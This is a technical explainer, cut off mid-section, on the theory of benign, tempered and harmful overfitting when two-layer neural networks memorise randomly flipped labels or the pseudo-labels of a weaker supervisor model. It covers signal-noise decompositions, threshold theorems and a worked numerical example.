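# Benign and harmful overfitting when a neural network learns from another model's wrong labels

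## Wrong labels, memorisation and supervisor models

A neural network learns to classify inputs, such as photographs, from examples that each carry a label, such as "dog". A training program adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until its answers agree with the labels. Some of the labels are usually wrong, and a large network can learn to reproduce every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. Such a network sometimes does badly on new inputs, as textbooks long taught it would, but in other cases its accuracy on them hardly suffers. Since about 2019, theorists have tried to work out what determines which of these happens. A newer version of the question concerns wrong labels that come from a weaker model instead of from chance.

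### How a small network trains

Training error is the share of training examples whose labels the network fails to reproduce. Test error is the probability that it misclassifies a new input from the same source. A network with zero training error interpolates its data. The source determines the lowest test error any classifier can achieve, and a classifier that achieves it is called Bayes-optimal (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*).

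An error count moves in jumps, which makes it awkward to minimise, so training works on a smooth substitute. Write the two classes as +1 and −1, and let the network output a number f(x) whose sign is its answer. The logistic loss on an example with label y is

ℓ = log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))).

The loss is 0.69 for an undecided output of 0, 0.02 for an output of 4 on the side of the label, and 4.02 for an output of 4 on the other side. Gradient descent computes how the average loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Each example's contribution to a step is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(y·f(x))). This factor starts near 0.5, falls to 0.02 when the output is 4 on the side of the label, and rises to 0.98 when it is 4 on the other side. An example with a wrong label therefore keeps changing the weights until the network fits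 that label, which is how prolonged training ends in interpolation.

Much of the theory concerns one small architecture, a two-layer convolutional network. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, build each input from two patches, x₁ and x₂, each a list of d numbers. The first layer consists of filters, which are weight vectors of the same length as a patch. A filter w multiplies a patch entry by entry and adds up the products, written ⟨w, x⟩. The result passes through the ReLU function, σ(z) = max{0, z}, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. (Cao and colleagues use a power of this function; Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, use it plain.) Of the 2m filters, m argue for the class +1 and m for −1:

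f(x) = (1/m) Σ [σ(⟨w₊, x₁⟩) + σ(⟨w₊, x₂⟩)] − (1/m) Σ [σ(⟨w₋, x₁⟩) + σ(⟨w₋, x₂⟩)].

The first sum runs over the positive filters and the second over the negative ones. The second layer averages and subtracts with fixed weights, so gradient descent changes only the filters. The network applies every filter to both patches, so it doesn't matter which patch holds the useful information.

### Random labels and the name "benign overfitting"

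Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. They trained ordinary image networks on the relabelled images without changing any settings. An Inception network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100 per cent accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78 per cent on test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100 per cent in training, and 85.75 per cent on test images.

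This was a problem for the classical theory, which, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, bounds the gap between training and test error by the capacity of the model class, roughly its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. A class that can fit random labels has close to the highest capacity possible, so the bound rules nothing out. The bound is the same for the run on true labels, since the network has not changed, so any explanation of the 85.75 per cent has to involve the data or the training procedure.

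Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the labels, the case most relevant here, by replacing each label with a random class with probability p. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption. Test error rose steadily with p, reaching the 90 per cent expected from random guessing only as p approached 1. So the networks memorised the wrong labels but still learned something from the right ones.

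Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, cite that experiment as their motivation, and the term "benign overfitting" comes from them. They studied a much simpler problem, predicting a number as a weighted sum of inputs when there are more weights than examples. Many choices of weights then fit the data exactly, and they took the one with the smallest norm (the shortest weight vector). Labels here are numbers with random errors of variance σ². Up to constant factors, the extra prediction error that comes from fitting those errors is

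σ² (k/n + n/R),

where n is the number of examples, k the number of input directions with large variance, and R an "effective rank" that counts the remaining directions, those that vary little and hardly matter for prediction.

A rough calculation shows where the second term comes from. Take 100 examples, each with 10,000 unimportant coordinates of equal variance. In so many dimensions, the unimportant parts of any two examples are nearly at right angles, so the fit can include a correction that reproduces one example's label error and barely changes the predictions for the others. The correction acts at full strength on its own example, but on a new input it acts at about 1/√10,000, or one hundredth, of full strength and with a random sign. A hundred such corrections add up to about √100 × 1/100, or a tenth of a typical label error. The square of a tenth is one hundredth, which equals n/R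 = 100/10,000. With only 200 unimportant coordinates, n/R would be one half, and the memorised errors would spoil predictions everywhere. In this setting, overfitting is benign only if the unimportant directions far outnumber the examples.

Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer the phrase "benign interpolation". They object to many later explanations that rely on networks having a bias towards simple solutions, because no theorem connects that kind of simplicity with low test error. The theorems on two-layer networks mostly avoid this objection, but they analyse gradient descent only on data whose distribution the theorist specifies in advance.

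### Benign, tempered and harmful

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples in two equally common classes, and 150 of the labels have been flipped at random. Assume also that the input fully determines the true label, so a classifier could in principle predict every true label. The following three artificial classifiers each reproduce all 1,000 training labels.

- One gives the true label everywhere except at the exact 150 inputs whose flipped labels it has stored. A new input practically never coincides with a stored one, so its error on new inputs is zero. This is benign overfitting: interpolation of flipped labels with test error at, or close to, the best possible.
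- The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the most similar training example. Given plenty of data that neighbour almost always has the right true class, but its label is wrong with probability 0.15, so the rule errs on 15 per cent of new inputs. Collecting more data with the same flip rate changes nothing. This is tempered overfitting.
- A lookup table recognises each training example by some irrelevant detail and tosses a coin for anything unfamiliar. It errs on half of all new inputs, an extreme case of harmful overfitting.

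Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) introduced the middle category, tempered overfitting, in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*. They classify overfitting by where test error settles as the number of examples grows without limit. It is benign if test error settles at the best possible value, catastrophic if it settles at chance (one half for two classes), and tempered if it settles somewhere in between. In the theorems on two-layer networks, "harmful" is a looser term, meaning that test error stays at least a constant amount above the best possible (0.1 in Kou and colleagues' theorem). A proof of harmful overfitting therefore gives a lower bound on the excess test error but does not establish whether the overfitting is tempered or catastrophic.

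In practice, overfitting usually seems to be tempered. Mallinar and colleagues found this in standard image networks trained to interpolation, and *Deep lifts* (2026) still treats it as the typical finding for noisy labels. This need not contradict the proofs of benign overfitting, because the settings differ. Mallinar and colleagues hold the input dimension fixed as the data grow, while *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all the benign results for neural networks need a dimension well above the number of examples.

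### Input noise is not label noise

In this literature, "noise" can mean either irrelevant detail in the input or wrong labels, and the theorems make little sense to a reader who confuses the two. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the dog is the signal, the part of the input that depends on the true label and recurs across dog pictures. The exact arrangement of the grass is input noise, because it is unrelated to the label and unique to that picture. A flipped label, such as "cat" for this photograph, is label noise and has nothing to do with the grass.

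In Cao and colleagues' model, one patch of each input is y·μ, a fixed signal vector μ multiplied by the true label y, and the other is a fresh random noise vector ξ, whose d entries have standard deviation σ. The length of ξ is close to σ√d, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is ‖μ‖/(σ√d). This ratio can be small. In the simulations in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), patches have 2,000 entries and σ = 0.1, so a noise vector has length about 4.5, while the signals have length 0.4 or 0.35.

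Input noise makes memorisation possible. Each gradient step adds small multiples of the training patches to the filters, so a filter can grow towards μ, towards the noise vectors of particular examples, or both. A filter that has grown towards the noise vector of one mislabelled example can produce the wrong label for that example and barely respond to anything else. Cao and colleagues note that when d exceeds the number of examples, a classifier built from noise vectors alone can fit the whole training set and be no better than random on new data.

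With 850 correct and 150 flipped labels, 850 examples push the filters toward using the signal μ correctly and 150 push them the other way, which leaves a surplus of 700 at the start of training. Only one example pushes the filters along each noise vector. Whether 700 small pushes outweigh single pushes from much longer vectors depends on the number of examples and the SNR.

### When the wrong labels come from a weaker model

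People train today's AI assistants in part by rating their answers, which assumes that a rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably judge safe to run. People may then have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, want to know how well that can work. Burns and colleagues proposed an analogy that anyone can test now. A small model, the supervisor, learns a task from true labels and then labels fresh examples. These labels are called pseudo-labels, since some are wrong. A larger model, the student, trains on them. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor,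 and it usually did in their experiments with language models. They hoped that a large pretrained model already represents the task well and needs the rough labels only to draw out what it already knows. In the two-layer theorems, the student starts from random weights, so anything it learns beyond its supervisor has to come from the training examples.

What matters then is where the supervisor's mistakes fall. Oh and colleagues give their data two kinds of signal, an easy one that the supervisor can learn and a hard one that it cannot; their illustration is a dog's face and its tail. In their simulations 40 per cent of examples contain only easy signals, 30 per cent only hard ones, and 30 per cent one of each. The supervisor, a network without the ReLU function, is provably right only half the time on the hard-only examples. It reached 85.1 per cent accuracy overall, which means about 150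 wrong labels in 1,000. The same 150 mistakes look quite different if chance makes them:

| Signals in the example | Examples | Wrong labels if chance flips 15% | Wrong labels from the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 400 | about 60 | almost none |
| Easy and hard | 300 | about 45 | almost none |
| Hard only | 300 | about 45 | about 150 |

Chance flips are unrelated to the input, so correct labels outnumber wrong ones in every row, by 255 to 45 even among the hard-only examples. The supervisor gets half of the hard-only examples in the last row wrong, so they give the student no net evidence about what the hard signal means. More hard-only examples would not help, since about 1,500 of 3,000 would have wrong labels. The student could learn the hard signal only from the middle row, where examples contain both signals and the easy one leads the supervisor to the right label.

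Random label errors and a supervisor's errors differ most in their effect when data is unlimited. If labels are flipped at random at a rate below one half, the classifier that fits them best still predicts the true labels. But a student fits a supervisor's labels best by reproducing the supervisor, including its errors, and Burns and colleagues remark that a student with infinite data should become a perfect copy.

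Human annotators' mistakes resemble a supervisor model's mistakes more than random flips do. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) distinguishes flips that are independent of the input from "instance-dependent" ones, which are more likely on hard cases such as blurred images. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that people mislabel misleading or ambiguous pictures more often, and that networks find such labels harder to learn from than synthetic flips at the same rate. In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024), some wrong labels form tight clusters, such as a group of deer that annotators had labelled as horses. A proof for randomly flipped labels therefore covers the easier case.

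### Two ways of counting test error

If chance flips training labels at rate p, it may flip test labels too, and theorists have to choose which labels to score against. Suppose a classifier contradicts the true label on a share e of new inputs. Scored against flipped test labels, it loses a point where it is right and the label is flipped, and where it is wrong and the label is not. Its measured error is

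(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = p + (1 − 2p)e.

A perfect classifier, with e = 0, has an error of p against flipped labels, and no classifier can have a lower one. At p = 0.15, the three classifiers described earlier have errors of 0, 0.15 and 0.5 against true labels, and of 0.15, 0.255 and 0.5 against flipped ones. Kou and colleagues measure error against flipped labels, so their best possible value is p, and harmful overfitting means an error of at least p + 0.1. Cao and colleagues have no flipped labels, so their best possible value is zero. They use "benign overfitting" to mean only that the network reaches a training loss close to zero and does well on new data.

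The formula fails for a supervisor's mistakes because they depend on the input. If a supervisor is wrong 15 per cent of the time, a student that copies it exactly has an error of 0 against its pseudo-labels, while a student that has learned the truth has an error of 0.15. Against the true labels, the two errors are reversed. Oh and colleagues therefore measure test error against the true labels, where a student can reach zero and their supervisor's error is 0.15.

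## Proofs for labels flipped at random

For one small network and one kind of artificial data, theorists can calculate, up to constant factors, how many examples it takes before fitting randomly flipped labels stops doing harm. They split every trained filter into a part that responds to the signal and a part that has memorised input noise, and compare their sizes.

### What a trained filter is made of

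Gradient descent changes a filter only by adding multiples of training patches to it. In Cao and colleagues' data each of those patches is either the signal μ, with a plus or a minus sign, or the noise vector ξᵢ of one of the n training examples. After any number of steps, a filter for class j (where j is +1 or −1) therefore has the form

w = w⁰ + j·γ·μ/‖μ‖² + ρ₁·ξ₁/‖ξ₁‖² + … + ρₙ·ξₙ/‖ξₙ‖².

Here w⁰ is the filter's small random starting value. The coefficient γ (gamma) measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and ρᵢ (rho) measures how far it has memorised the input noise of example i. Cao and colleagues call this the signal-noise decomposition. Because the terms are divided by squared lengths, and random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular to one another and to μ, multiplying the filter with the signal of its own class gives about γ, and multiplying it with ξᵢ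 gives about ρᵢ. A network with a large γ and small ρᵢ does well on both training examples and new inputs, while one with a small γ and large ρᵢ reproduces its training labels but does no better than chance on new inputs.

All the coefficients start at zero. Write gᵢ for the factor 1/(1 + e^(yᵢ·f(xᵢ))), which determines how much example i contributes to a step, and η for the step size. With the plain ReLU function, one step changes a filter's coefficients as follows:

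change in γ = (η/nm)·‖μ‖²·(sum of gᵢ over correctly labelled examples − sum of gᵢ over flipped ones)

change in ρᵢ = ±(η/nm)·‖ξᵢ‖²·gᵢ

Both formulas include only patches that activate the filter's ReLU. The sign in the second formula is plus if the filter belongs to the class given by example i's label, and minus otherwise. In each step, γ receives many small contributions and each ρᵢ receives a single large one, because ‖ξᵢ‖² is about σ²d, which is usually much larger than ‖μ‖².

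### The threshold without flipped labels

Cao and colleagues prove their theorem for data with only correct labels, and their activation function is ReLU raised to a power q greater than 2. With this activation, a coefficient grows faster as it gets larger. Once one part of the filter is large enough to fit the training labels, the factors gᵢ shrink and the other part almost stops growing.

The time each part needs follows from its starting point. If the initial weights have scale σ₀, a filter's first response to the signal is about σ₀‖μ‖ and its first response to a noise vector about σ₀σ√d. Working through the growth rates, the signal part needs a time proportional to 1/‖μ‖^q. A noise part needs a time proportional to n/(σ√d)^q, with the extra n because only one example in n feeds it. The signal part gets there first if

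n·SNR^q > 1.

The theorem makes this precise up to logarithmic factors. When n·SNR^q is large enough, γ reaches a constant size in at least one filter of each class, every ρᵢ stays near its starting scale, and both training and test loss come close to zero. When n·SNR^q is small enough, the network memorises the noise vectors, γ stays near its starting scale, and the test loss remains at a constant level however low the training loss falls. The proof needs a very high dimension d, at least of order m⁴n⁴ for q = 3.

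In the good case, the network memorises almost nothing, because the signal alone is enough to fit the training set. But on a flipped example, the signal leads the network to the true label, and a network whose ρᵢ are all near zero cannot produce the flipped one. To interpolate flipped labels, it has to memorise input noise. Cao and colleagues remark that they could add flipped labels without changing their key message, but they would first need to prove that γ can still have a large effect on new inputs despite that memorisation.

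### The theorem with flipped labels

Kou and colleagues give such a proof. They use the plain ReLU function, flip each label with probability p, and no longer require the noise vectors to be exactly perpendicular to μ. Their conditions involve a large constant C, whose value they do not specify, and a small permitted probability of failure δ:

- The dimension d is at least C·n² and at least C·n‖μ‖²/σ², each multiplied by logarithmic factors.
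- The signal satisfies ‖μ‖² ≥ C·σ²·log(n/δ), so it is somewhat longer than a typical single entry of a noise vector.
- The flip rate p is at most 1/C.
- The number of examples n and the number of filters m each exceed a multiple of the other's logarithm.
- The starting weights and the step size are small.

Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, gradient descent brings the training loss below any chosen ε in a number of steps proportional to nm/(ηεσ²d), up to logarithmic factors. Choosing ε = 1/(4n) guarantees that the network reproduces every training label, flipped ones included. Its test error, counted against flipped labels, then depends on how n‖μ‖⁴ compares with σ⁴d:

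- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ⁴d, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ⁴d)).
- If n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

Overfitting is therefore benign in the first case and harmful in the second. Both bounds still hold if training continues past this point, for any number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, d, n and m.

The transition is sharp, as Kou and colleagues call it, in the sense that the same combination of quantities appears in both conditions. But C₁, C₂ and C₃ are unspecified constants, and the theorem does not cover data that falls between the two conditions, so nobody can use it to compute how many examples a particular dataset requires. It does establish how that number scales. Doubling the dimension doubles it, and doubling the length of the signal divides it by 16.

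### Why flipped labels do not cancel the signal

In the earlier example of 1,000 labels with 150 flipped, all the factors gᵢ start near 0.5, so the 850 correct examples outweigh the 150 flipped ones and γ grows. But γ could shrink later if the network fitted all the correct labels first. Their factors might fall to 0.02 while those of the flipped examples rose to 0.98, and the sums in the formula for γ would be 850 × 0.02 = 17 for the correct examples and 150 × 0.98 = 147 for the flipped ones. From then on, every step would reduce γ. The flipped examples outweigh the correct ones as soon as their factors are more than 850/150, or about 5.7, times as large.

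Kou and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two examples' factors stays below a constant throughout training. The high dimension makes this possible. On a training input, the network's output comes almost entirely from the memorised noise of that example, because the other noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to it and the signal is comparatively short. How fast ρᵢ grows depends on gᵢ and ‖ξᵢ‖², and ‖ξᵢ‖² is close to σ²d for every example. So the network fits each of the n examples almost independently and at nearly the same speed, whether its label is right or wrong.

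When the network's output on one example exceeds its output on another, each measured in the direction of its label, the first example's factor becomes smaller than the second's. Training then takes larger steps on the second example until the gap closes. A gap of 1 can reduce the first factor to as little as 1/e, or 37 per cent, of the second. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, had already proved a bound of this kind for a smooth activation function, building on an argument by Chatterji and Long for linear classifiers. Their proof depends on that smoothness, which the plain ReLU lacks. Kou and colleagues instead track the ρᵢ directly, using the fact that a filter that responds to a training example's noise vector at the start of training continues to respond to it.

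The theorem requires a small p because bounding the ratio of factors protects the signal only if the correct examples outnumber the flipped ones by more than the bound. If the bound were 5, for example, the proof would work at a flip rate of 15 per cent but fail at 20 per cent. The proof doesn't cover flip rates just below one half, even though most labels would still be correct.

### Where the threshold comes from

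If the network fits all examples at the same speed, a single number ρ can replace every ρᵢ, and the threshold follows from a short calculation. The calculation leaves out constant factors, including the factor 1 − 2p by which flipped labels slow the growth of γ.

In each step, γ gains an amount proportional to n·‖μ‖², and ρ gains an amount proportional to σ²d, with the same proportionality factor. Hence

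γ ≈ n·(‖μ‖²/(σ²d))·ρ = n·SNR²·ρ.

Kou and colleagues prove that this proportion holds, up to constants, at every moment of training.

Now give the network a new input. Its signal patch moves the output by about γ towards the right answer. Its noise patch also draws a small response from the n memorised vectors. As in the linear problem of Bartlett and colleagues, each of them acts at about 1/√d of full strength and with a random sign, so together they disturb the output by about

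ρ·√(n/d).

Divide the signal's effect by the disturbance and ρ cancels:

γ / (ρ·√(n/d)) = √n·‖μ‖²/(σ²·√d).

The square of this ratio is n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d), the quantity in the theorem. The upper bound contains an exponential because the probability that a Gaussian disturbance exceeds k times its typical size falls roughly like exp(−k²/2). More data helps because the signal's effect grows in proportion to n, while the disturbance grows only as √n. Longer training doesn't change the ratio, since it raises γ and ρ together.

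A flipped training example gives a limit in the other direction. Its own noise vector moves the output by ρ towards the flipped label, and the signal moves it by γ towards the true one. The network can reproduce the flipped label only if ρ exceeds γ, which means that n·SNR² must be below 1. Together with the threshold, this leaves a window for benign overfitting:

σ⁴d/‖μ‖⁴ < n < σ²d/‖μ‖².

The upper end of the window is ‖μ‖²/σ² times the lower end, so the window is nonempty only if ‖μ‖ > σ. The theorem's condition on ‖μ‖² guarantees this, and its requirement that d exceed n‖μ‖²/σ² keeps n below the upper end.

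But the upper end, n·SNR² = 1, depends on the assumption that all the ρᵢ are equal. Beyond it, flipped examples lag behind correct ones. Their factors gᵢ then stay larger, so their ρᵢ can keep growing until they exceed γ. The network may therefore still interpolate flipped labels beyond this point, but this explanation of why doing so is harmless no longer applies.

### A worked example

No paper gives the following numbers. They are rough arithmetic with every constant and logarithm set to 1.

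Let σ = 1, d = 1,000,000 and ‖μ‖² = 100. A noise vector then has length 1,000 and the signal has length 10, so the SNR is 0.01. The threshold is n = 1,000,000/100² = 100 examples, and n·SNR² reaches 1 at n = 10,000.

| Examples | Effect of the signal on a new input | Disturbance from memorised noise | Ratio | Error against true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001ρ | 0.0032ρ | 0.32 | 38% |
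| 100 | 0.01ρ | 0.01ρ | 1 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.1ρ | 0.032ρ | 3.2 | 0.08% |

The last column is calculated by treating the disturbance as Gaussian. With 10 examples the network is only slightly better than chance, and with 1,000 it is almost always right, although it reproduces every flipped label in both cases.

The two networks behave similarly on the training inputs, however. With 1,000 examples, the output is about ρ + 0.1ρ = 1.1ρ where the label is correct and ρ − 0.1ρ = 0.9ρ where it is flipped. Even in the benign case, ten elevenths of the output on a correctly labelled training example comes from memorised noise. Someone who examined only the network's fit to its training data would conclude that it had learned almost nothing. The signal dominates on new inputs only because the memorised part is nearly zero there.

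With 1,000 examples, n² and d are both a million, so this case is at the edge of what the theorem covers, and it falls outside once constants and logarithms are restored. The proof has to bound the combined overlap between one training example's noise vector and all the others. It allows for an overlap of order n/√d, as if all n terms had the same sign, while the rough calculation uses √(n/d). The condition d ≥ n² may therefore be due more to the method of proof than to how the network behaves.

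The threshold depends strongly on the activation function. Putting the same SNR of 0.01 into Cao and colleagues' formula with q = 3 gives a threshold of 1/0.01³, or one million examples, instead of 100. These numbers violate their condition on d by a wide margin, so this is only an indication. With the plain ReLU, signal and memorised noise grow in a fixed proportion, and a small γ is enough if the disturbance is even smaller. With q = 3, the network learns the much longer noise vectors faster at the start and then barely learns the signal.

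### What happens below the threshold

The figure of 0.1 in the lower bound is a by-product of the proof. The network misclassifies a new input when its response to the noise patch outweighs the signal and has the wrong sign. Kou and colleagues show that below the threshold there is a fixed vector, no longer than 0.06σ, and that adding it to the noise patch changes the noise response by several times the signal's effect. Shifting a Gaussian vector by so little changes the probability of any event by at most 0.03. They deduce that the noise response must outweigh the signal on at least 22 per cent of inputs. It has the wrong sign half the time, so the network contradicts the true label on at least 11 per cent of inputs. The error measured against flipped labels is therefore at least p + 0.11(1 − 2p), which is at least p + 0.1 for small p. The actual error can be much higher, and in the rough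 calculation it approaches one half as n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) goes to zero.

Whether this error comes from memorisation or from too little data depends on how the data present the signal. In the data Frei and colleagues study, each input is a single vector, the sum of a signal (the true label times μ) and a random noise vector. For Gaussian noise, they cite a result by Giraud and Verzelen showing that, below the same threshold, no learning method can guarantee an error close to zero, even with clean labels. Any method would therefore do badly there, including a network that interpolates its labels.

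In the two-patch data of Kou and colleagues, by contrast, one patch of every example is exactly μ or −μ. Comparing the patches of two examples is enough to find μ, and a few more labels would show which sign goes with which class. The examples therefore contain enough information to learn the classes even below the threshold, but gradient descent on this network fails to use it because the noise patches are so much longer than μ. The lower bound applies to this training method, and a regulariser or a different architecture could in principle do better on the same examples.

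### The simulations

Kou and colleagues ran their network on data that follow their definition exactly, with 20 training examples, a flip rate of 10 per cent, σ = 1 and ten filters per class. They varied the dimension from 100 to 1,100 and the length of the signal from 1 to 11, trained for 100 steps, and measured the error on 1,000 new examples. Training loss fell below 0.01 in every case. They present the resulting map of test errors as support for the theorem.

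The experiment supports the exact form of the threshold only rather weakly. With constants ignored, n‖μ‖⁴ = σ⁴d puts the boundary at a signal length of about 1.5 when d = 100 and about 2.7 when d = 1,100. An elevenfold change in dimension moves the boundary by less than a factor of two, so a somewhat different exponent would produce similar results. The experiment also always used 20 examples, so it did not test the prediction of most practical interest, which is how the test error changes with more data.

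In a more informative run, with d = 100 and a signal of length 5, the training loss approached zero, so the network fitted even the flipped labels. The test error fell to 0.1, which is the flip rate and therefore the lowest possible error. This is benign overfitting, but the run breaks two of the theorem's conditions, since n² is 400, four times d, and n·SNR² is 5, well above the limit of 1 that holds for equal ρᵢ.

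In the same setting, the gap between the best-fitted and worst-fitted training examples never exceeded 6, which agrees with the claim that the gap stays bounded. But a gap of 6 allows one example's factor to be up to e⁶, or about 400, times another's, and with two flipped labels among 20, a ratio of 9 would be enough to cancel the signal. So the measured gap alone does not explain the good result. At least in this small case, benign overfitting evidently occurs beyond what the proof covers, and the equal-speed argument is not the whole reason for it.

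### Other activations and adversarial flips

Because Frei and colleagues add signal and noise together, they can use an ordinary fully connected network, which multiplies each filter with the whole input. Their activation is a smoothed "leaky" ReLU, whose slope is reduced for negative values but never zero. In units where σ = 1, they prove that the network fits all its labels and has a test error of at most

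p + 2·exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C·d)).

This has the same form as the upper bound of Kou and colleagues, and it holds for a network of any width and for arbitrarily long training. No matching proof shows that this network does badly below the threshold, although for Gaussian data the result by Giraud and Verzelen fills most of that gap.

Their theorem is more general in that the flips may depend on the input, which matters when the wrong labels come from a model. An adversary may even choose which labels to corrupt, provided the overall share is at most a small constant. But the theorem does not cover a supervisor that is right only half the time on hard-only examples. Every input in the theorem's data carries the same signal, so a small share of wrong labels leaves a large majority of correct ones to learn it from. The supervisor's labels on hard-only examples contain no such majority.

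### Data that no linear classifier can separate

In all the data so far, a linear boundary separates the classes, which leaves open whether benign overfitting depends on this. Two groups studied the standard exception, XOR (exclusive or). For two perpendicular vectors a and b, inputs of class +1 contain a + b or −a − b, and inputs of class −1 contain a − b or −a + b. An input and its negative then have the same label, so a linear classifier is right exactly half the time.

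Meng, Zou and Cao (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, put such a signal in one patch and Gaussian noise in the other, flip a small share p of the labels, and train the same network as Kou and colleagues. They find the same threshold. If n‖μ‖⁴ exceeds a multiple of σ⁴d, the test error is at most p plus an exponentially small term, and if n‖μ‖⁴ is below a smaller multiple, the error stays a constant amount above p. Up to constants, the harder XOR task needs no more examples than the easier one. They also cover the case where the two classes' signals point in nearly the same direction, which requires a separate proof.

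Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, add the signal to the noise, as Frei and colleagues do. After one step of gradient descent, the network fits all its training labels, including the flipped ones, but its test error is close to one half. At that point it behaves like a linear classifier, which in high dimension can fit any labels but can't represent XOR. During later steps the filters gradually turn towards the four signal directions, and the test error against true labels falls to nearly zero while the network still fits every training label. Researchers call such a delayed improvement "grokking", and none of the other proofs show it.

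So the same network goes from catastrophic to benign overfitting on the same data while its training error stays at zero. Zero training error is therefore not enough to tell which kind of overfitting a network has.

This result has stronger requirements than the one by Meng and colleagues. The signal must satisfy ‖μ‖² ≥ C·n^0.51·√d, which makes n‖μ‖⁴/d larger than n², while the usual threshold is only a constant. The step size must be large relative to the starting weights, so that the first step overwrites them. The guarantee covers only the first √n steps, because Xu and colleagues cannot show that the examples' factors gᵢ remain nearly equal after that. They leave open what happens if training continues.

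### When the input noise is informative

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, attribute a mismatch between theory and practice to the assumption that input noise has the same distribution in every class. The theory predicts harmful overfitting whenever input noise is strong enough, but large networks rarely show it, and experiments suggest that memorising unusual examples can even improve accuracy. In their model, which allows more than two classes, each class has its own fixed matrix that shapes the noise, so noise patches tend to be more alike within a class than between classes.

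They prove that a network can reach a low test error in two ways. The first is the familiar one, learning a strong signal. When all classes have the same unstructured noise, it gives the same rate as the theorem of Kou and colleagues. The second works only for unusual inputs. If noise patches within a class are similar enough, the noise memorised from training examples responds to a new input of that class and helps the network classify it. Overfitting is harmful only if both ways fail. The bound also gets worse for one class as the other classes gain examples, because the network then memorises more of their noise.

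This correction is sensible, but it addresses a somewhat different question. Noise whose shape depends on the class carries information about the label, so part of what the network memorises is a second, weaker signal. The definition of an "unusual" input also depends on the trained network, because it selects inputs whose noise patch already produces a strong response in the filters of the correct class. The model has no flipped labels, so the theorem does not cover memorising them. Under these assumptions, memorising a flipped example should hurt, because it would attach one class's noise pattern to another class.

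### Attention, and the limits of high dimension

*Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) extends the analysis to transformers, the architecture of current language models, which use a mechanism called attention to weight the parts of an input. It studies training with flipped labels and concludes that the boundary of benign overfitting depends on the SNR and the number of examples, not on the flip rate. This fits the two-layer theorem, where p raises the lowest achievable error but does not appear in the threshold. The paper's experiments use flip rates from 0.1 to 20 per cent.

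*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies image transformers trained on inputs altered slightly to provoke mistakes. It proves that overfitting is benign when n·SNR² is at least a constant and the alterations are small compared with the signal. In the worked example, that condition would require about 10,000 examples instead of 100. The condition is at the opposite end of the window from the case Kou and colleagues analyse, in a range where the network relies mainly on the signal even for its training inputs.

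All the proofs for two-layer networks described here need an input dimension of at least the order of n². Real datasets have far fewer dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so n² is 2.5 billion, about 800,000 times the dimension. Frei and colleagues acknowledge that their proof relies heavily on high dimension, which keeps the examples nearly perpendicular and prevents those with flipped labels from having an outsized effect. They leave open whether a network with enough weights to fit every label can still overfit benignly when the examples outnumber the input's dimensions.

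## Proofs that memorised labels do harm in low dimension

When the input dimension d is much larger than the number of examples n, memorising one flipped label barely affects a network's output on other inputs. In one dimension, it must affect them, because almost every new input lies between two training points on the line, and an output that changes gradually has to depend on both.

Suppose 1,000 training points lie evenly along an interval of length 1, 150 of them have flipped labels, and the network's output runs in a straight line from each point to the next. The output crosses zero halfway between a flipped point and a correctly labelled neighbour, so the network misclassifies a stretch of length 1/1,000 around each flipped point. The 150 stretches add up to 0.15. With 10,000 points and the same share of flipped labels, the stretches are a tenth as long but there are ten times as many,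 so the error is still 0.15.

In higher dimensions the wrong regions can be much smaller. A ball centred on a flipped example and reaching its nearest neighbour contains about 1/n of all new inputs. If the output becomes correct again halfway to that neighbour, the wrong region is a ball with half the radius and 2^(−d) of the volume, which is one eighth for d = 3 and about one millionth for d = 20. The total error is then roughly p·2^(−d), where p is the flip rate, so it falls as the dimension grows but not as data is added. This is a rough calculation, though several theorems follow the same pattern.

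### A proof for data on a line

Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that overfitting is tempered in one dimension. In their task, the true label is +1 everywhere, but each training label is flipped to −1 with probability p. The inputs are drawn uniformly from an interval, and each neuron of the two-layer ReLU network has a bias, a trainable constant added before the ReLU.

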